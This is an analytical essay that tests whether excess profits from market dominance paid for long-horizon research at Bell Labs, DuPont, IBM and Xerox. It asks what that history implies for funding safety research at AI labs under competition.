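# Monopoly profits and long-horizon corporate research, from Bell Labs to safety research in AI labs

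## The argument and the terms it uses

A corporate research laboratory is a part of a company where scientists and engineers look for new knowledge and inventions that aren't closely tied to the company's existing products. Several of the most famous ones belonged to companies with little competition. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system until its break-up in the 1980s, owned Bell Laboratories, where John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley invented the transistor. IBM dominated the market for large computers, and Xerox the market for copiers, when their laboratories did much of their best-known work. Google, which dominated search advertising, later paid for much of the research behind today's AI systems.

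The pattern goes back to the first generation of American industrial science. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2022) covers 466 American firms that patented inventions between the world wars. Of these, 312 ran a laboratory and 201 published in scientific journals, with the top 8% of the publishing firms producing three quarters of the articles. Firms that invested in science tended to be large market leaders with few rivals. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that these are associations, and market power is only part of their explanation. American universities then lagged behind Europe's in parts of chemistry and physics, so firms that needed the science often had to do it themselves.

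The same question now arises about AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They too employ people whose work may bring in little or no revenue. Some of them do safety research, which includes making models behave as intended (alignment research), understanding them, and testing and containing their dangers. If monopoly profits paid for Bell Labs, perhaps something similar pays for safety research, and stiffer competition might end it.

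### Five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Dominant firms paid for long-horizon research out of excess profits.
2. Without those profits, firms would not have done much of that research.
3. Safety research in AI labs is the same kind of spending.
4. AI labs pay for it with the same kind of money.
5. So safety research would shrink under margin compression.

Long-horizon research is research whose payoff to the firm is many years away, uncertain or absent. Excess profit, which economists also call rent, is profit above what a firm needs to keep capital in the business under competition. It usually comes from market power, the ability to keep prices above cost without losing most customers to rivals. Margin compression is a lasting fall in the share of revenue a firm keeps after its running costs, usually because of price competition or rising costs.

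Some conclude from this that protecting the labs' profit margins protects safety. On that view, an antitrust case against a leading lab, or a subsidy for its cheaper rivals, harms safety in a way that the price of AI does not reflect.

The premises do not all depend on one another. The history in the first two could be right but have little relevance to AI labs, if those labs pay for safety work with investors' money or do it because customers insist. Premise 5 could be true even if all the others are false, since a firm in trouble may cut safety research along with everything else. The policy conclusion also assumes that a lab with protected margins would spend the extra money on safety rather than, for example, on training a bigger model.

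### Revenue, margins and excess profit

People who discuss the wealth of technology companies often confuse large revenue, high gross margins, accounting profit and excess profit. A hypothetical AI company shows how much these can differ. The figures exclude tax and interest.

| Invented AI company, one year | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 |
| Cost of running its models for customers | 4.0 |
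| Gross profit (gross margin 60%) | 6.0 |
| Research, including the training of new models | 4.0 |
| Sales and administration | 1.0 |
| Operating profit (operating margin 10%) | 1.0 |
| Return investors require: 12% on $15 billion of capital | 1.8 |
| Excess profit | −0.8 |

This company has no excess profit, even though it has large revenue, an accounting profit, and a 60% gross margin, which is higher than most manufacturers'. Its investors could earn more by putting their $15 billion elsewhere at similar risk, and they stay only because they expect more later. The gross margin is also weak evidence of market power. Training a model is expensive and running it is cheap, so any AI company that hopes to recover its training costs has to charge well above the cost of answering a query.

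Spare cash is the internal funds a firm has left after paying for everything it must do to compete. If the invented company must spend another $1 billion on chips to keep up with rivals, it has no spare cash, whatever its accounts show.

Margins of this size are also fragile. Suppose a rival forces the company to cut prices by 10% and it sells no more than before. Revenue falls to $9 billion, costs stay at $9 billion, and the operating margin drops from 10% to zero. The forum post *Unit economics vs the singularity* describes how prices could fall much further. Customers can easily switch between AI providers, and distillation (training a cheap model on the outputs of a better one) lets followers catch up, so competition might push prices down to the cost of computing. The invented company would then take in $4 billion and spend all of it on serving customers, leaving nothing for safety research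 or any other research.

Accountants subtract research spending before they calculate profit, which complicates premises 1 and 4. A firm that spends its whole surplus on research will seem to have had none. The fair test adds back spending on research that the firm could drop without losing ground to rivals. Suppose the invented company spends $1.5 billion on such research. Without that spending, its operating profit would be $2.5 billion and its excess profit $0.7 billion. Excess profit is then paying for a little under half of the optional research, and patient investors are paying for the rest.

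### Why markets underfund basic research

Basic research is done for understanding, with no particular product in view. The standard explanation of why companies do too little of it comes from the economist Richard Nelson, who published *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* in 1959 while working at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Apresentação*, the introduction to a Brazilian reprint, Albuquerque (2008) identifies the argument's two central ideas. Research becomes more uncertain as it moves from applied to basic, and many of the benefits of basic research go to people who did not pay for it.

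Suppose a research project costs C and has a probability p of producing a discovery with total value V to society, of which the firm can keep a share s. On average, society gains if p × V is greater than C, but the firm gains only if p × s × V is greater than C. Economists call s the appropriability of the research. The spillover is the benefit that goes to others, including rivals.

A $10 million project with a one in ten chance of a discovery worth $400 million has an expected benefit of $40 million, so society should want it done. A firm that can keep 15% of the benefit expects $6 million and would not fund the project. A dominant firm might keep 40%, because it sells to most of the customers who would use the discovery, so it expects $16 million and would fund it. Arora and colleagues give roughly this explanation for why the interwar firms they studied invested in research. Those firms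 were big enough to capture much of the value of their discoveries and had few rivals to whom the discoveries could leak.

Now suppose the benefit arrives only after fifteen years. At a discount rate of 8% a year, society's $40 million is worth about $12.6 million today, still more than the cost. The dominant firm's $16 million is worth about $5 million, less than the cost, so it too should reject the project. The project would lose money however much cash the firm had.

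This is the weak point of premise 2. If spare profits led firms to do research they would otherwise have refused, something besides the expected return must have influenced the decision. One possible explanation is the size of the firm. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998), a single firm may hesitate to risk most of its money on a project that will probably fail, even when success would be enormously valuable, whereas the public sector can pool many such risks. A very large company can pool some of them too. Alternatively, outsiders may refuse to lend for work they cannot judge, so that firms have to fund research internally, or managers of very profitable firms may be able to spend on things their shareholders would refuse if they looked closely. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when margins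 fall, and only some of them require excess profit.

By Albuquerque's account, Nelson's 1959 paper favoured universities, treated basic research as a matter for deliberate public policy, and suggested that firms might share the cost of some projects. Nelson did not conclude that monopolies should do the work. In 2006, in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, he stood by most of this, but he had been wrong to assume that nobody could patent basic findings. He had also come to think that much basic research starts from practical puzzles. Irving Langmuir, a chemist at General Electric, for example, made fundamental discoveries in surface chemistry while finding out why light bulbs turned black. Nelson also came to doubt that probabilities describe research well, since the people involved often cannot imagine the path a discovery will take. The p in the formula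 is therefore a convenience, and no research manager knows its value.

Some of this reasoning carries over to safety research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many of the potential harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, so companies may have too little incentive to reduce them. But "safety" covers work with very different payoffs. A travel agency, for example, will pay to stop its chatbot from giving customers bad legal advice. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) builds a mathematical model of such cases, in which one AI provider serves several competing businesses. In the model, competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it cannot collect the full value of a safer AI model from its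 customers. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks.

Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, has proposed counting as safety only the part of the work that does not also improve performance. Companies already fund the rest for ordinary commercial reasons. Premise 3 is far more plausible for safety work in this narrow sense. This is also where premise 5 would matter, because Dafoe thinks stronger competition leads the remaining competitors to put more into winning and less into everything else.

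### Who has made the comparison

The economics writer Noah Smith, in *The dream of bringing back Bell Labs*, observes that Google can pay for AI research out of its "quasi-monopoly in search advertising", and that no comparable company exists in energy. Smith tentatively proposes creating one, a national electricity monopoly required by its charter to do research. The law would cap its profit margins, so the research would depend more on a secure position and a long time horizon than on excess profit. AT&T was similar for much of its history, as a regulated company that could recover research costs through telephone charges. Premise 1 may therefore fit Bell Labs, its most famous example, rather badly.

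Kling's blog post *Google and Bell Labs* reprints a reader's comment arguing that the core business of the big internet companies earns so much that shareholders ask few questions about side projects. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) doesn't mention Bell Labs but describes the same arrangement, in which Google's cash lets DeepMind's scientists do exploratory research without worrying much about revenue. The same article reports that OpenAI projects a loss of $14 billion for 2026. This fits poorly with premise 4, because a company losing that much depends on investors who hope for future profit.

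The comparison also appears in arguments about antitrust. *Should we break up Google DeepMind*, a forum post, urges regulators to consider a break-up, but warns that splitting Google might make advertising cheaper while harming American leadership in AI, and cites Bell Labs as the precedent. It also cites Intel as an example of dominance leading to complacency.

These writers all discuss research in general. For safety, the closest thing to an official statement of premise 5 is a passage in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. The report argues that firms in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs tend to underinvest in safety, and gives the example of early airlines with thin margins, which sometimes skimped on safety procedures to keep fares low. It concedes that direct studies of the AI market are lacking,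 and that damage to a company's reputation might counteract this tendency. The airline example also concerns known procedures, and firms may not treat open-ended research the same way.

### Market power as a reward for innovation

Goldstein and Salib (2026) give a more developed defence of market power in AI in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, and their main claim is that AI is not one, because followers catch up too cheaply. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model for a little over $5 million, excluding the research leading up to it. Any period of monopoly pricing should therefore be short.

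They then ask what to do if the leading labs earn excess profits anyway, and answer that nothing should be done, at least for now. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, for the idea of a "sweet spot" between too much competition and too little. Firms need rivals to push them, but they also need to be able to profit from what they invent. A handful of labs at the frontier, with cheap imitators months behind, might be close to the best arrangement. The labs' temporary profits reward them for advancing, and the imitators soon compete those profits away, so the labs have to advance again. Economists disagree about how market power affects innovation. Joseph Schumpeter saw large firms with market power as engines of progress, while Kenneth Arrow pointed to the replacement effect, in which a monopolist has less incentive to innovate when a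 new product would displace profits it already earns. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes competition as a key driver of innovation and raises the concern that the AI industry is becoming less competitive.

This argument is about innovation, and excess profit is the reward for building a better model. In the five premises, excess profit instead funds work that may never earn that reward. Safety research earns it only to the extent that customers will pay for a safer product. Goldstein and Salib say in a footnote that they are very sympathetic to worries about existential risk, but they set those worries aside as "orthogonal" to market power. If premises 4 and 5 are right, existential risk and market power are connected. The connection would not entirely favour safety, because the profits that might pay for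 safety research would also reward faster progress at the frontier, which some people worried about existential risk want to slow down.

One of their scenarios shows how a company with thin margins can still have a large research budget. They imagine four AI companies in 2045, each with $10 trillion in annual revenue and, because of fierce competition, a profit margin of about 1%, or $100 billion. Each company could spend a thousandth of its revenue, or $10 billion a year, on safety research. It could also raise its profit by a tenth by dropping that research.

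## Research paid for in the telephone bill: the Bell System

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, paid for research with a small share of their very large revenue, while regulators limited their profits. AT&T ran the long-distance lines and owned most of the stock of the local telephone companies, such as Pacific Telephone and Telegraph in California. It also owned Western Electric, which made the telephones and switches. Bell Laboratories, founded in 1925, did research and development for the whole group.

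### From the subscriber to the laboratory

Subscribers paid their local telephone company, which paid AT&T a licence fee, usually a percentage of the local company's revenue. AT&T used the fee to pay for research at Bell Labs and for its headquarters departments, which advised the local companies. When a local company asked its state regulator to approve its prices, it listed the fee as an operating cost. If the regulator accepted the cost, it set prices high enough to cover it. The National Research Council, in *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006), describes the fee as a tax on the local companies' revenues and says it was more than enough to fund almost six decades of research on nearly every aspect of telecommunications.

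The California Public Utilities Commission, in *Decision No. 42529* (1949), traced the history of the fee.

| Starting date | Licence fee |
|---|---|
| 1880 | Arrangement begins, not yet a percentage of revenue |
| 1902 | 4½% of gross revenue |
| 1929 | 1½% |
| October 1948 | 1% |

The commission attributed the reductions to criticism and pressure from regulators and courts. But research lost less funding than the table suggests. Justice McReynolds wrote in *S. W. Tel. Co. v. Pub. Serv. Comm*, a 1923 US Supreme Court ruling, that the 4½% also covered the rent of receivers, transmitters and other telephone parts. When Pacific described the services it received in 1948, it listed research, operating advice, patent licences, and help with finance and purchasing, but no such rent. Revenue was also growing, so the fee on Pacific's Californian business rose from $1.2 million a year in 1937 to $2.8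 million in 1946, although the percentage stayed the same.

On a Californian household's telephone bill of $10 a month in 1949, Pacific owed AT&T 1%, or 10 cents. Across all calls within the state, the 1% came to about $2.5 million a year, of which the commission accepted $2.25 million as a reasonable cost. So the household's bill covered 9 of the 10 cents as a cost of service, and the other cent came out of Pacific's profit. Only part of the 10 cents reached Bell Labs. If half did, the household paid about 5 cents a month for research, or half a cent per dollar of its bill.

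Development, which turned inventions into equipment that factories could make and telephone companies could run, cost far more than research. Western Electric paid for much of it and recovered the cost in the price of the equipment it sold to the local companies, whose subscribers paid for the equipment over its working life. The armed forces paid for military projects, including radar and, during the Cold War, missile defence. The physicist and historian Riordan (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, estimates that "a few pennies" of every dollar spent on toll calls supported research and development at Bell Labs and Western Electric. This is more than the whole licence fee, as expected if most of the money went to development.

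By the early 1980s Bell Labs had about 25,000 staff and an annual budget of $2 billion, according to Gertner's *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026). These totals combine research and development, but the National Research Council cites a count of about 1,200 researchers in 1981, or about one employee in twenty. Even if each researcher cost twice as much as the average employee, the research that made Bell Labs famous would have taken only about a tenth of the budget.

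### A cost rather than a share of profit

State commissions regulated the local companies by their rate of return. A commission added up a company's reasonable costs, added a fair return on the value of its property, and set prices to bring in the total. Suppose a telephone company has costs of $80 million before research and property worth $100 million, and the commission allows a 6% return on that property. The table shows the effect of spending $1 million on research.

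| $ million a year | No research | Research, cost allowed | Research, cost disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 80 | 81 | 81 |
| Revenue from subscribers | 86 | 87 | 86 |
| Profit | 6 | 6 | 5 |

When the commission allows the cost, subscribers pay for the research (cost pass-through) and profit stays at $6 million. If the commission disallows it, the owners pay, much as they would at an unregulated firm that cannot raise its prices.

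The California Supreme Court explained the difference when Pacific challenged the commission's decision. Traynor (1950), in *Pacific Tel. & Tel. Co. v. Public Utilities Com*, wrote for the majority that the commission could not dictate the terms of Pacific's contract with its parent, but could leave unreasonable payments out of the prices it set, "insuring that any excessive costs will be met from Pacific's profits". Most of the licence fee was included in those prices, so telephone customers paid for it.

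Pass-through also changes the effect of cutting research. An unregulated firm that drops a $1 million project has $1 million more profit. If the telephone company did the same, the commission would eventually lower prices by that amount, so the owners would gain only until the next review. AT&T's managers therefore had much less to gain from cutting research than managers elsewhere, but they did have to worry that regulators would disallow the fee. In 1923 the Supreme Court protected the fee after Missouri's regulator disallowed 55% of one company's payment. McReynolds wrote that the state did not own the company and had no general power to manage it. By 1949 the California Public Utilities Commission could cite later rulings requiring a telephone company to prove its costs reasonable, especially when it was paying its own parent. The dispute went on for decades. Judge Abbott, for example,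 heard an appeal after a Kansas regulator disallowed part of Southwestern Bell's payment under a contract amended in 1963.

The objection in California was mainly to setting the fee as a percentage of revenue, rather than to paying for research. The percentage bore no relation to the work AT&T did, and three temporary price increases had raised the fee by about $330,000 a year with almost no extra service in return. The commission's staff also thought that subscribers should not pay AT&T's expenses as an investor in its subsidiaries. A witness for cities in the Los Angeles area did want to take the cost of Bell Labs out of the fee, but would have added it to the price of Western Electric's equipment, so subscribers would still have paid it, though more slowly.

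AT&T argued that the fee was too small. It calculated that serving California had cost it more than $4 million in 1946, and it received $2.8 million. If so, some of the work depended on AT&T's other income, including dividends from the local companies. But AT&T's figure included a return on a large sum of money it held ready for its subsidiaries. The commission's staff left out this return and calculated a cost of $2.4 million.

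AT&T may still have earned excess profit, since regulators may have allowed too high a return and Western Electric had a captive market in the local telephone companies. But AT&T could pay for research without excess profit as long as its subscribers had nowhere else to go. Otherwise, a rival with no laboratory could have charged a little less and taken them. For Bell Labs, premise 1 is therefore right about market power and mostly wrong about excess profit. This matters for AI labs because they have neither captive subscribers nor a regulator that lets them add research to the bill.

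### What the monopoly contributed

Apart from the fee, three features of the Bell System could explain its long-horizon research. It had steady revenue, it had no rival in telephone service that could exploit its discoveries, and it owned the whole network in which it would use them. The transistor and information theory are good tests of these explanations because Bell Labs produced both within about a year and they were very different kinds of work.

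Steady revenue helped with the transistor mainly by letting Bell Labs hire the right people early. During the Depression, Mervin Kelly, later its president, could offer jobs to young physicists when most companies and universities could not. He hired William Shockley, whose group later tried and failed to build a semiconductor amplifier. When John Bardeen joined in early 1946, Shockley asked him to find out why. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the surface of the material were blocking the electric field. According to Riordan, Bardeen and Walter Brattain were then free to do basic research on these surface states, and in November 1947 they made the accidental discovery that led to the transistor. Many firms could have afforded this last stage, which took less than two years, but a company short of cash would have found it harder to justify the preceding decade of salaries and failed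 attempts.

The lack of a rival also mattered, because the transistor spread widely to other firms. Gordon Teal left Bell Labs for Texas Instruments, and Shockley left to start a semiconductor company in California. Such firms made a great deal of money from transistors, but they did not take telephone customers from AT&T. In Nelson's terms, Bell could keep only a small share of a huge benefit, but the share that went to others did Bell little harm. A radio or computer manufacturer would have risked more by sharing the same discovery.

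Owning the telephone network gave Bell practical problems to research and a place to use the results. Long-distance calls needed amplifiers, and the vacuum tubes in them used a lot of power. Even a small improvement was valuable because the company could install it across the country. Gertner thinks this link between the laboratory, the factory and the network may be the real secret of Bell Labs' success. However, the transistor was first used on a large scale in hearing aids, and only later in the telephone network.

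In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon published information theory, a mathematical account of how much information a channel can carry. By his theory, a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise can carry at most about 30,000 bits a second, whatever equipment is at each end. Shannon needed a salary and freedom from other duties, but no expensive apparatus. Many smaller companies could have paid for the work, so Bell's wealth explains less here than it does with the transistor.

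Bell could hardly have kept Shannon's theory to itself once he had published it, but publication was probably easier to accept because Bell had no telephone rival. Owning the network also gave Bell an obvious interest in knowing how much each of its thousands of cables and radio links could carry. But the digital networks that made the fullest use of the theory came decades later, and Bell's managers in 1948 could not have put a value on them.

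Comparison with other countries also suggests that monopoly alone does not explain Bell Labs. Gertner observes that telephone companies elsewhere did not do this kind of work. Many of them were state monopolies with steady revenue and a national network. John Mayo, a later president of Bell Labs, told Gertner that one could only speculate about why Kelly and his colleagues invested so much in "the unknown". Riordan gives much of the credit to Kelly, who hired outstanding scientists and let them choose their own methods, provided that their topics might improve communications. The Bell monopoly made such a laboratory affordable, but less ambitious managers could have spent far less on research and still run a telephone company.

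### The 1956 decree

No antitrust decree obliged AT&T to pay for Bell Labs, though people often say one did. The decree they usually have in mind dates from 1956, when Bell Labs was already 31 years old and had produced both the transistor and information theory. It settled a 1949 lawsuit in which the US government accused the Bell System of monopolising telephone equipment and tried to break it up. AT&T survived intact, but had to license its existing patents without charge and stay out of industries other than telecommunications. Neither condition required it to do research. The story may come from confusing the decree with the licence fee, which state regulators let AT&T recover but did not order it to spend on science.

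The decree did make Bell's past research more useful to others. It opened 7,820 patents to free licensing, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents, and 58% of them had their main use outside telecommunications. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues used the decree to test whether a dominant firm's patents hold back other inventors. They compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's with how often they cited similar patents that the decree did not affect. Bell was a dominant supplier in only one of the many industries its patents covered, so they could also see whether free licences worked differently there. The study circulated in 2017 and appeared in an economics journal in 2020.

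According to the 2017 figures, other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations, in the first five years. More than two thirds of the increase came from young or small companies and individual inventors. In a separate comparison, the total number of patents grew by 25% more in fields with newly free Bell patents than in similar fields without them. The economists roughly estimate that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money.

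Almost all of the increase was outside telecommunications. A new telecommunications company could use Bell's patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to, because AT&T controlled the local telephone companies. They bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made.

Citations are an imperfect measure of invention. A company has less reason to hide that it built on a patent once the patent is free to use, so some of the increase could reflect companies citing more openly. The growth in the total number of patents is harder to explain this way. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, also said that the antitrust suit had allowed the independent semiconductor industry "to really get started".

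The study measures what other inventors did with old discoveries. It does not settle whether Bell would have done as much research if it had known in advance that it would have to give the patents away. An ordinary company might well have done less. But Bell had the licence fee, which did not depend on royalties, and its laboratory kept growing after 1956, from about 1,000 researchers in 1960 to 1,200 in 1981. Pass-through seems to have made Bell unusually tolerant of losing its patents, so the same order could do more damage to research at a firm that relies on them.

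### Slow use of its own inventions

The Bell System was much better at inventing things than at using them. In *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, a reply to Riordan, the historian Butler (2010) writes that AT&T often waited before introducing what Bell Labs had created, drawing on a history of Western Electric written with Stephen Adams. In the 1950s, AT&T's products had an average life cycle of about 20 years. By 1996, twelve years after the Bell System's break-up, people in the business told Butler and Adams that this had fallen to about six months. The National Research Council agrees that Bell adopted some of its own technologies very slowly and others not at all. Bell largely shelved its early work on magnetic recording, for example.

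AT&T had financial reasons to delay introducing new technology. Suppose it installs a switch for $20 million and plans to recover the cost from subscribers over 20 years. After eight years, it still has $12 million to recover. If Bell Labs then invents a better switch, AT&T must either persuade regulators to let subscribers pay for both or take a loss on the old one. A competitor with no old switches wouldn't have this problem, and fear of such a competitor would push AT&T to move faster. With no competitor, AT&T could wait until subscribers had paid for the old equipment. Butler thinks this freedom helped make basic research affordable, because a monopoly could introduce disruptive inventions gradually and still earn an adequate return on them.

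Some delays were not AT&T's fault. Its engineers had the idea of a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s but did not test one until the late 1970s, in Chicago. This was partly because the Federal Communications Commission resisted setting aside the necessary radio frequencies until the early 1970s, and partly because some of the technical problems were very hard. AT&T had less excuse for banning customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines, a ban the government eventually forced it to drop. While the ban lasted, subscribers who were paying for Bell's research could not buy a better telephone from another company.

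## Research paid for by unregulated dominance: DuPont, IBM and Xerox

DuPont, IBM and Xerox had no regulator adding the cost of research to their customers' bills, so they are a better test of premise 1 than Bell. They broadly support it, but their most famous long-horizon research cost less than people tend to assume, and fear of losing a strong position sometimes mattered as much as the profits that position brought.

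### DuPont

DuPont started in explosives. According to Hagley's *Company Chronology*, it became the largest American producer in 1902 by buying a leading rival, and in 1911 a court forced it to give up many of its acquisitions. It then moved into chemicals, largely with other people's inventions. Mueller's *The Origins of the Basic Inventions Underlying Du Pont's Major Product* (1962) traced the 25 most important products and processes that DuPont introduced between 1920 and 1950, and credited DuPont's own scientists with only ten. Rayon and cellophane came from France, and polyethylene from the British company ICI.

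DuPont's market power varied by product. It was strong in cellophane, where DuPont held exclusive North American rights and successfully lobbied for a 60% import tariff. In the 1930s and 1940s DuPont had about 75% of the American market, and its one serious competitor, Sylvania, worked under a DuPont licence. Scherer (2005), in *Technological Innovation and Monopolization*, reports that Sylvania paid a 2% royalty, which jumped to at least 30% if it produced more than its quota. The courts eventually cleared DuPont of monopoly because cellophane competed with waxed paper and other wrappings. Some economists call this reasoning the "cellophane fallacy", because even a monopolist raises its price until customers start turning to substitutes.

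In December 1926 Charles Stine, the head of DuPont's chemical department, proposed that the company pay for "pure science work" aimed at discovering new facts rather than improving products. The executive committee agreed in March 1927. According to Distillations' *Nylon*, Stine got $25,000 a month ($300,000 a year), permission to hire 25 chemists, and a new building that the chemists called Purity Hall. By comparison, DuPont spent $1 million on rayon research alone in 1934.

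DuPont's long-horizon research programme existed because senior managers chose to pay for it centrally. High profits in one part of the company did not automatically produce basic research there. Mueller found that the cellophane business had a research budget of $588,372 in 1935, most of it for improving products and processes and none for fundamental work. The sole purpose of an earlier cellophane project was to patent alternatives that a competitor might use.

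DuPont's great research success was nylon. In 1928 its chemical director, Charles Stine, hired Wallace Carothers, a Harvard chemist who wanted to prove that polymers were long chains of small molecules. Two years later, a colleague of Carothers made a polyester that could be pulled into an elastic thread, but it melted at too low a temperature to survive ironing. The search for a usable fibre stalled until 1934, when a new chemical director, Elmer Bolton, urged Carothers to try again. In February 1935 the group made the polymer that became nylon, and DuPont began selling it nationally for stockings in 1940.

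Mueller found a good estimate of the cost in a report by an ICI visitor who had studied the project in 1938.

| Nylon | $ million |
|---|---|
| Research, up to the pilot plant | 0.79 |
| Pilot plant | 0.39 |
| Developing the market | 0.78 |
| Total before the first full-scale factory | 1.96 |
| Earnings before tax in 1948 alone | 37.9 |

The 1948 earnings were about 19 times the total cost, and 45% of the money DuPont had invested in the nylon business. Many companies without a monopoly could have afforded $2 million over a decade if they accepted the risk of finding nothing, but being able to keep the profits from a discovery was probably the more important condition. DuPont kept nylon to itself until 1951, when it licensed other producers, partly to meet demand and partly to avoid an antitrust suit.

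DuPont greatly expanded its research after the war. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019), in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, draw on the historians David Hounshell and John Kenly Smith to give two reasons. Nylon and the synthetic rubber neoprene had persuaded managers that fundamental research was profitable. The Justice Department was also investigating the company, and in 1947 it sued over cellophane, which made buying technology look riskier than inventing it. Antitrust pressure explains this expansion better than the 1927 programme, since DuPont kept acquiring outside inventions for twenty years after 1927. Still, the postwar expansion is evidence against the assumption that a threat to market power must reduce research.

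In the 1960s the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* published more papers from DuPont's central laboratory than from MIT and Caltech combined. By the early 1980s DuPont's laboratories employed about 6,000 people and cost more than $1 billion a year, on sales of about $30 billion. In the 1990s managers began asking more often how a project would help the business. DuPont closed the central laboratory in 2016, after pressure from activist investors, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist.

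### IBM

IBM's market power came from mainframes, the large computers that big organisations used. IBM opened its first full research laboratory in 1945 out of spite, according to MIT Technology Review's *Into the Big Blue Yonder*. A Harvard researcher had failed to credit the company for its part in a pioneering computer, and Thomas Watson, who ran IBM, wanted to build a better one. IBM set up a separate research division in 1956 and opened its main laboratory, at Yorktown Heights near New York, in 1961.

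IBM's spending on research and development grew faster than its profits. The American Institute of Physics' *IBM Cuts Research in Physical Sciences at Yorktown Heights and Almaden* (1993) cites a history of the industry in which IBM's R&D spending equaled about 15% of net income in the 1940s, 35% in the 1950s and 50% in the 1960s. This spending prepared the way for System/360, IBM's highly successful family of mainframes, so research helped create the dominance that later paid for IBM's research.

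Most of IBM's research and development money went to development. In the early 1990s the research division received about $550 million a year of the $5.1 billion total. IBM's researchers invented the standard memory cell of modern computers and the simplified processor design known as RISC. They also won Nobel prizes in two successive years in the 1980s, for a microscope that can image single atoms and for new superconductors. Ralph Gomory, a former research director, told Arora and colleagues that IBM played down the microscope to investors, fearing that the share price would drop. If so, the managers were protecting work they thought shareholders would rather not fund.

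Mainframes lost ground to personal computers and workstations during the 1980s. IBM's planners had forecast in 1976 that personal systems would be a $100 billion market by 1991. They were nearly right, but IBM ended up with only about 15% of the hardware sales. In the second quarter of 1993 the company lost about $8 billion, and it made severe cuts under Louis Gerstner, who had just taken over as chief executive.

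| IBM | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All R&D, from 1993, over about two years | $5.1 billion | just over $3.1 billion | almost −40% |
| Research division budget, same period | $550 million | $430 million | −22% |
| Research division staff, 1993 plan | 3,200 | about 2,600 | −18% |
| Physicists working in physics, 1993 plan | 330 | 220 | −33% |

The research division lost a smaller share of its money than the rest of R&D, and the cuts fell mainly on work far from IBM's products. James McGroddy, the division's former head and now IBM's head of science and technology, limited "disconnected" research, meaning basic research unrelated to those products, to 3% of research spending. That would be about $13 million a year on a budget of $430 million.

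IBM's financial losses and a shift in computing research from materials and hardware to software both contributed to the cuts. The shift hurt physicists everywhere, and Bell Labs was making similar changes at a time when AT&T's shares were doing very well. But the American Institute of Physics observed that the cuts went much deeper at IBM. The shift to software can explain why physics suffered most, and the losses probably explain why IBM cut so much at once.

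The division's survival also depended on one executive's opinion. Gerstner later admitted that, as the new boss, he had considered splitting it up among the business groups. McGroddy had prepared a report on what research had contributed to IBM, and gave him a five-hour tour of the main laboratory, which changed Gerstner's mind.

By the late 1990s IBM's research division had more money than before the crisis and was back to about 3,000 employees. IBM's laboratories employed 1,200 people with doctorates in 1998, not far below the 1,300 of 1979. But the work had changed. Paul Horn, who became research director in 1996, replaced the division's old motto, "famous for its science and technology and vital to IBM", with "vital to IBM's future success". Horn's managers said they had dropped only long shots such as neutrino detection and still did fundamental research in areas that mattered to the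 company. Jerry Woodall, a distinguished former IBM researcher, thought the managers had virtually eliminated research driven by curiosity.

### Xerox

Xerox is the clearest example of excess profit. Its 914 copier, launched in 1959, cost about $2,000 to make, far more than office copiers then sold for, so the company, then called Haloid, leased it instead. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) gives the terms as $95 a month, including 2,000 copies, plus 4 cents for each further copy. Customers made about 2,000 copies a day. Over 20 working days that is 40,000 copies, for which a customer paid $1,615 a month. At that rate, the income from leasing a machine could cover its manufacturing cost in under six weeks, although Xerox also had to pay for service and support. Its annual revenue rose from $30 million to $2.5 billion by 1972.

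Only Xerox could sell a copier that used ordinary paper. It had more than 2,000 patents, refused to license them to rival manufacturers, and sued IBM for infringement as soon as IBM entered the market in 1970. *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023) puts Xerox's share of the American market at close to 95% in 1972 and ranks it 17th among American companies by return on shareholders' equity.

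Xerox's chief executive, Peter McColough, founded the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Growth in copier revenue was starting to slow, and McColough wanted Xerox to lead in handling information of every kind. In 1969, Xerox had paid about a billion dollars for a computer manufacturer, which it shut down in 1975. So PARC was part of an expensive attempt to find a second business while copier revenue could still fund the search.

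PARC's success depended on more than Xerox's money. *A History of Silicon Valley* lists that money first among the reasons, but also mentions able managers, a weak job market after cuts in federal research, and the difficulty of funding a start-up. Mervin Kelly had recruited for Bell Labs in similar conditions during the Depression. PARC also hired many people from a government-funded group at the Stanford Research Institute that had already developed the mouse and early versions of the graphical screen, so Xerox was paying to continue work that taxpayers had first funded. During the 1970s PARC's researchers built a personal computer with windows and icons, the laser printer, and Ethernet, a way of linking computers in an office.

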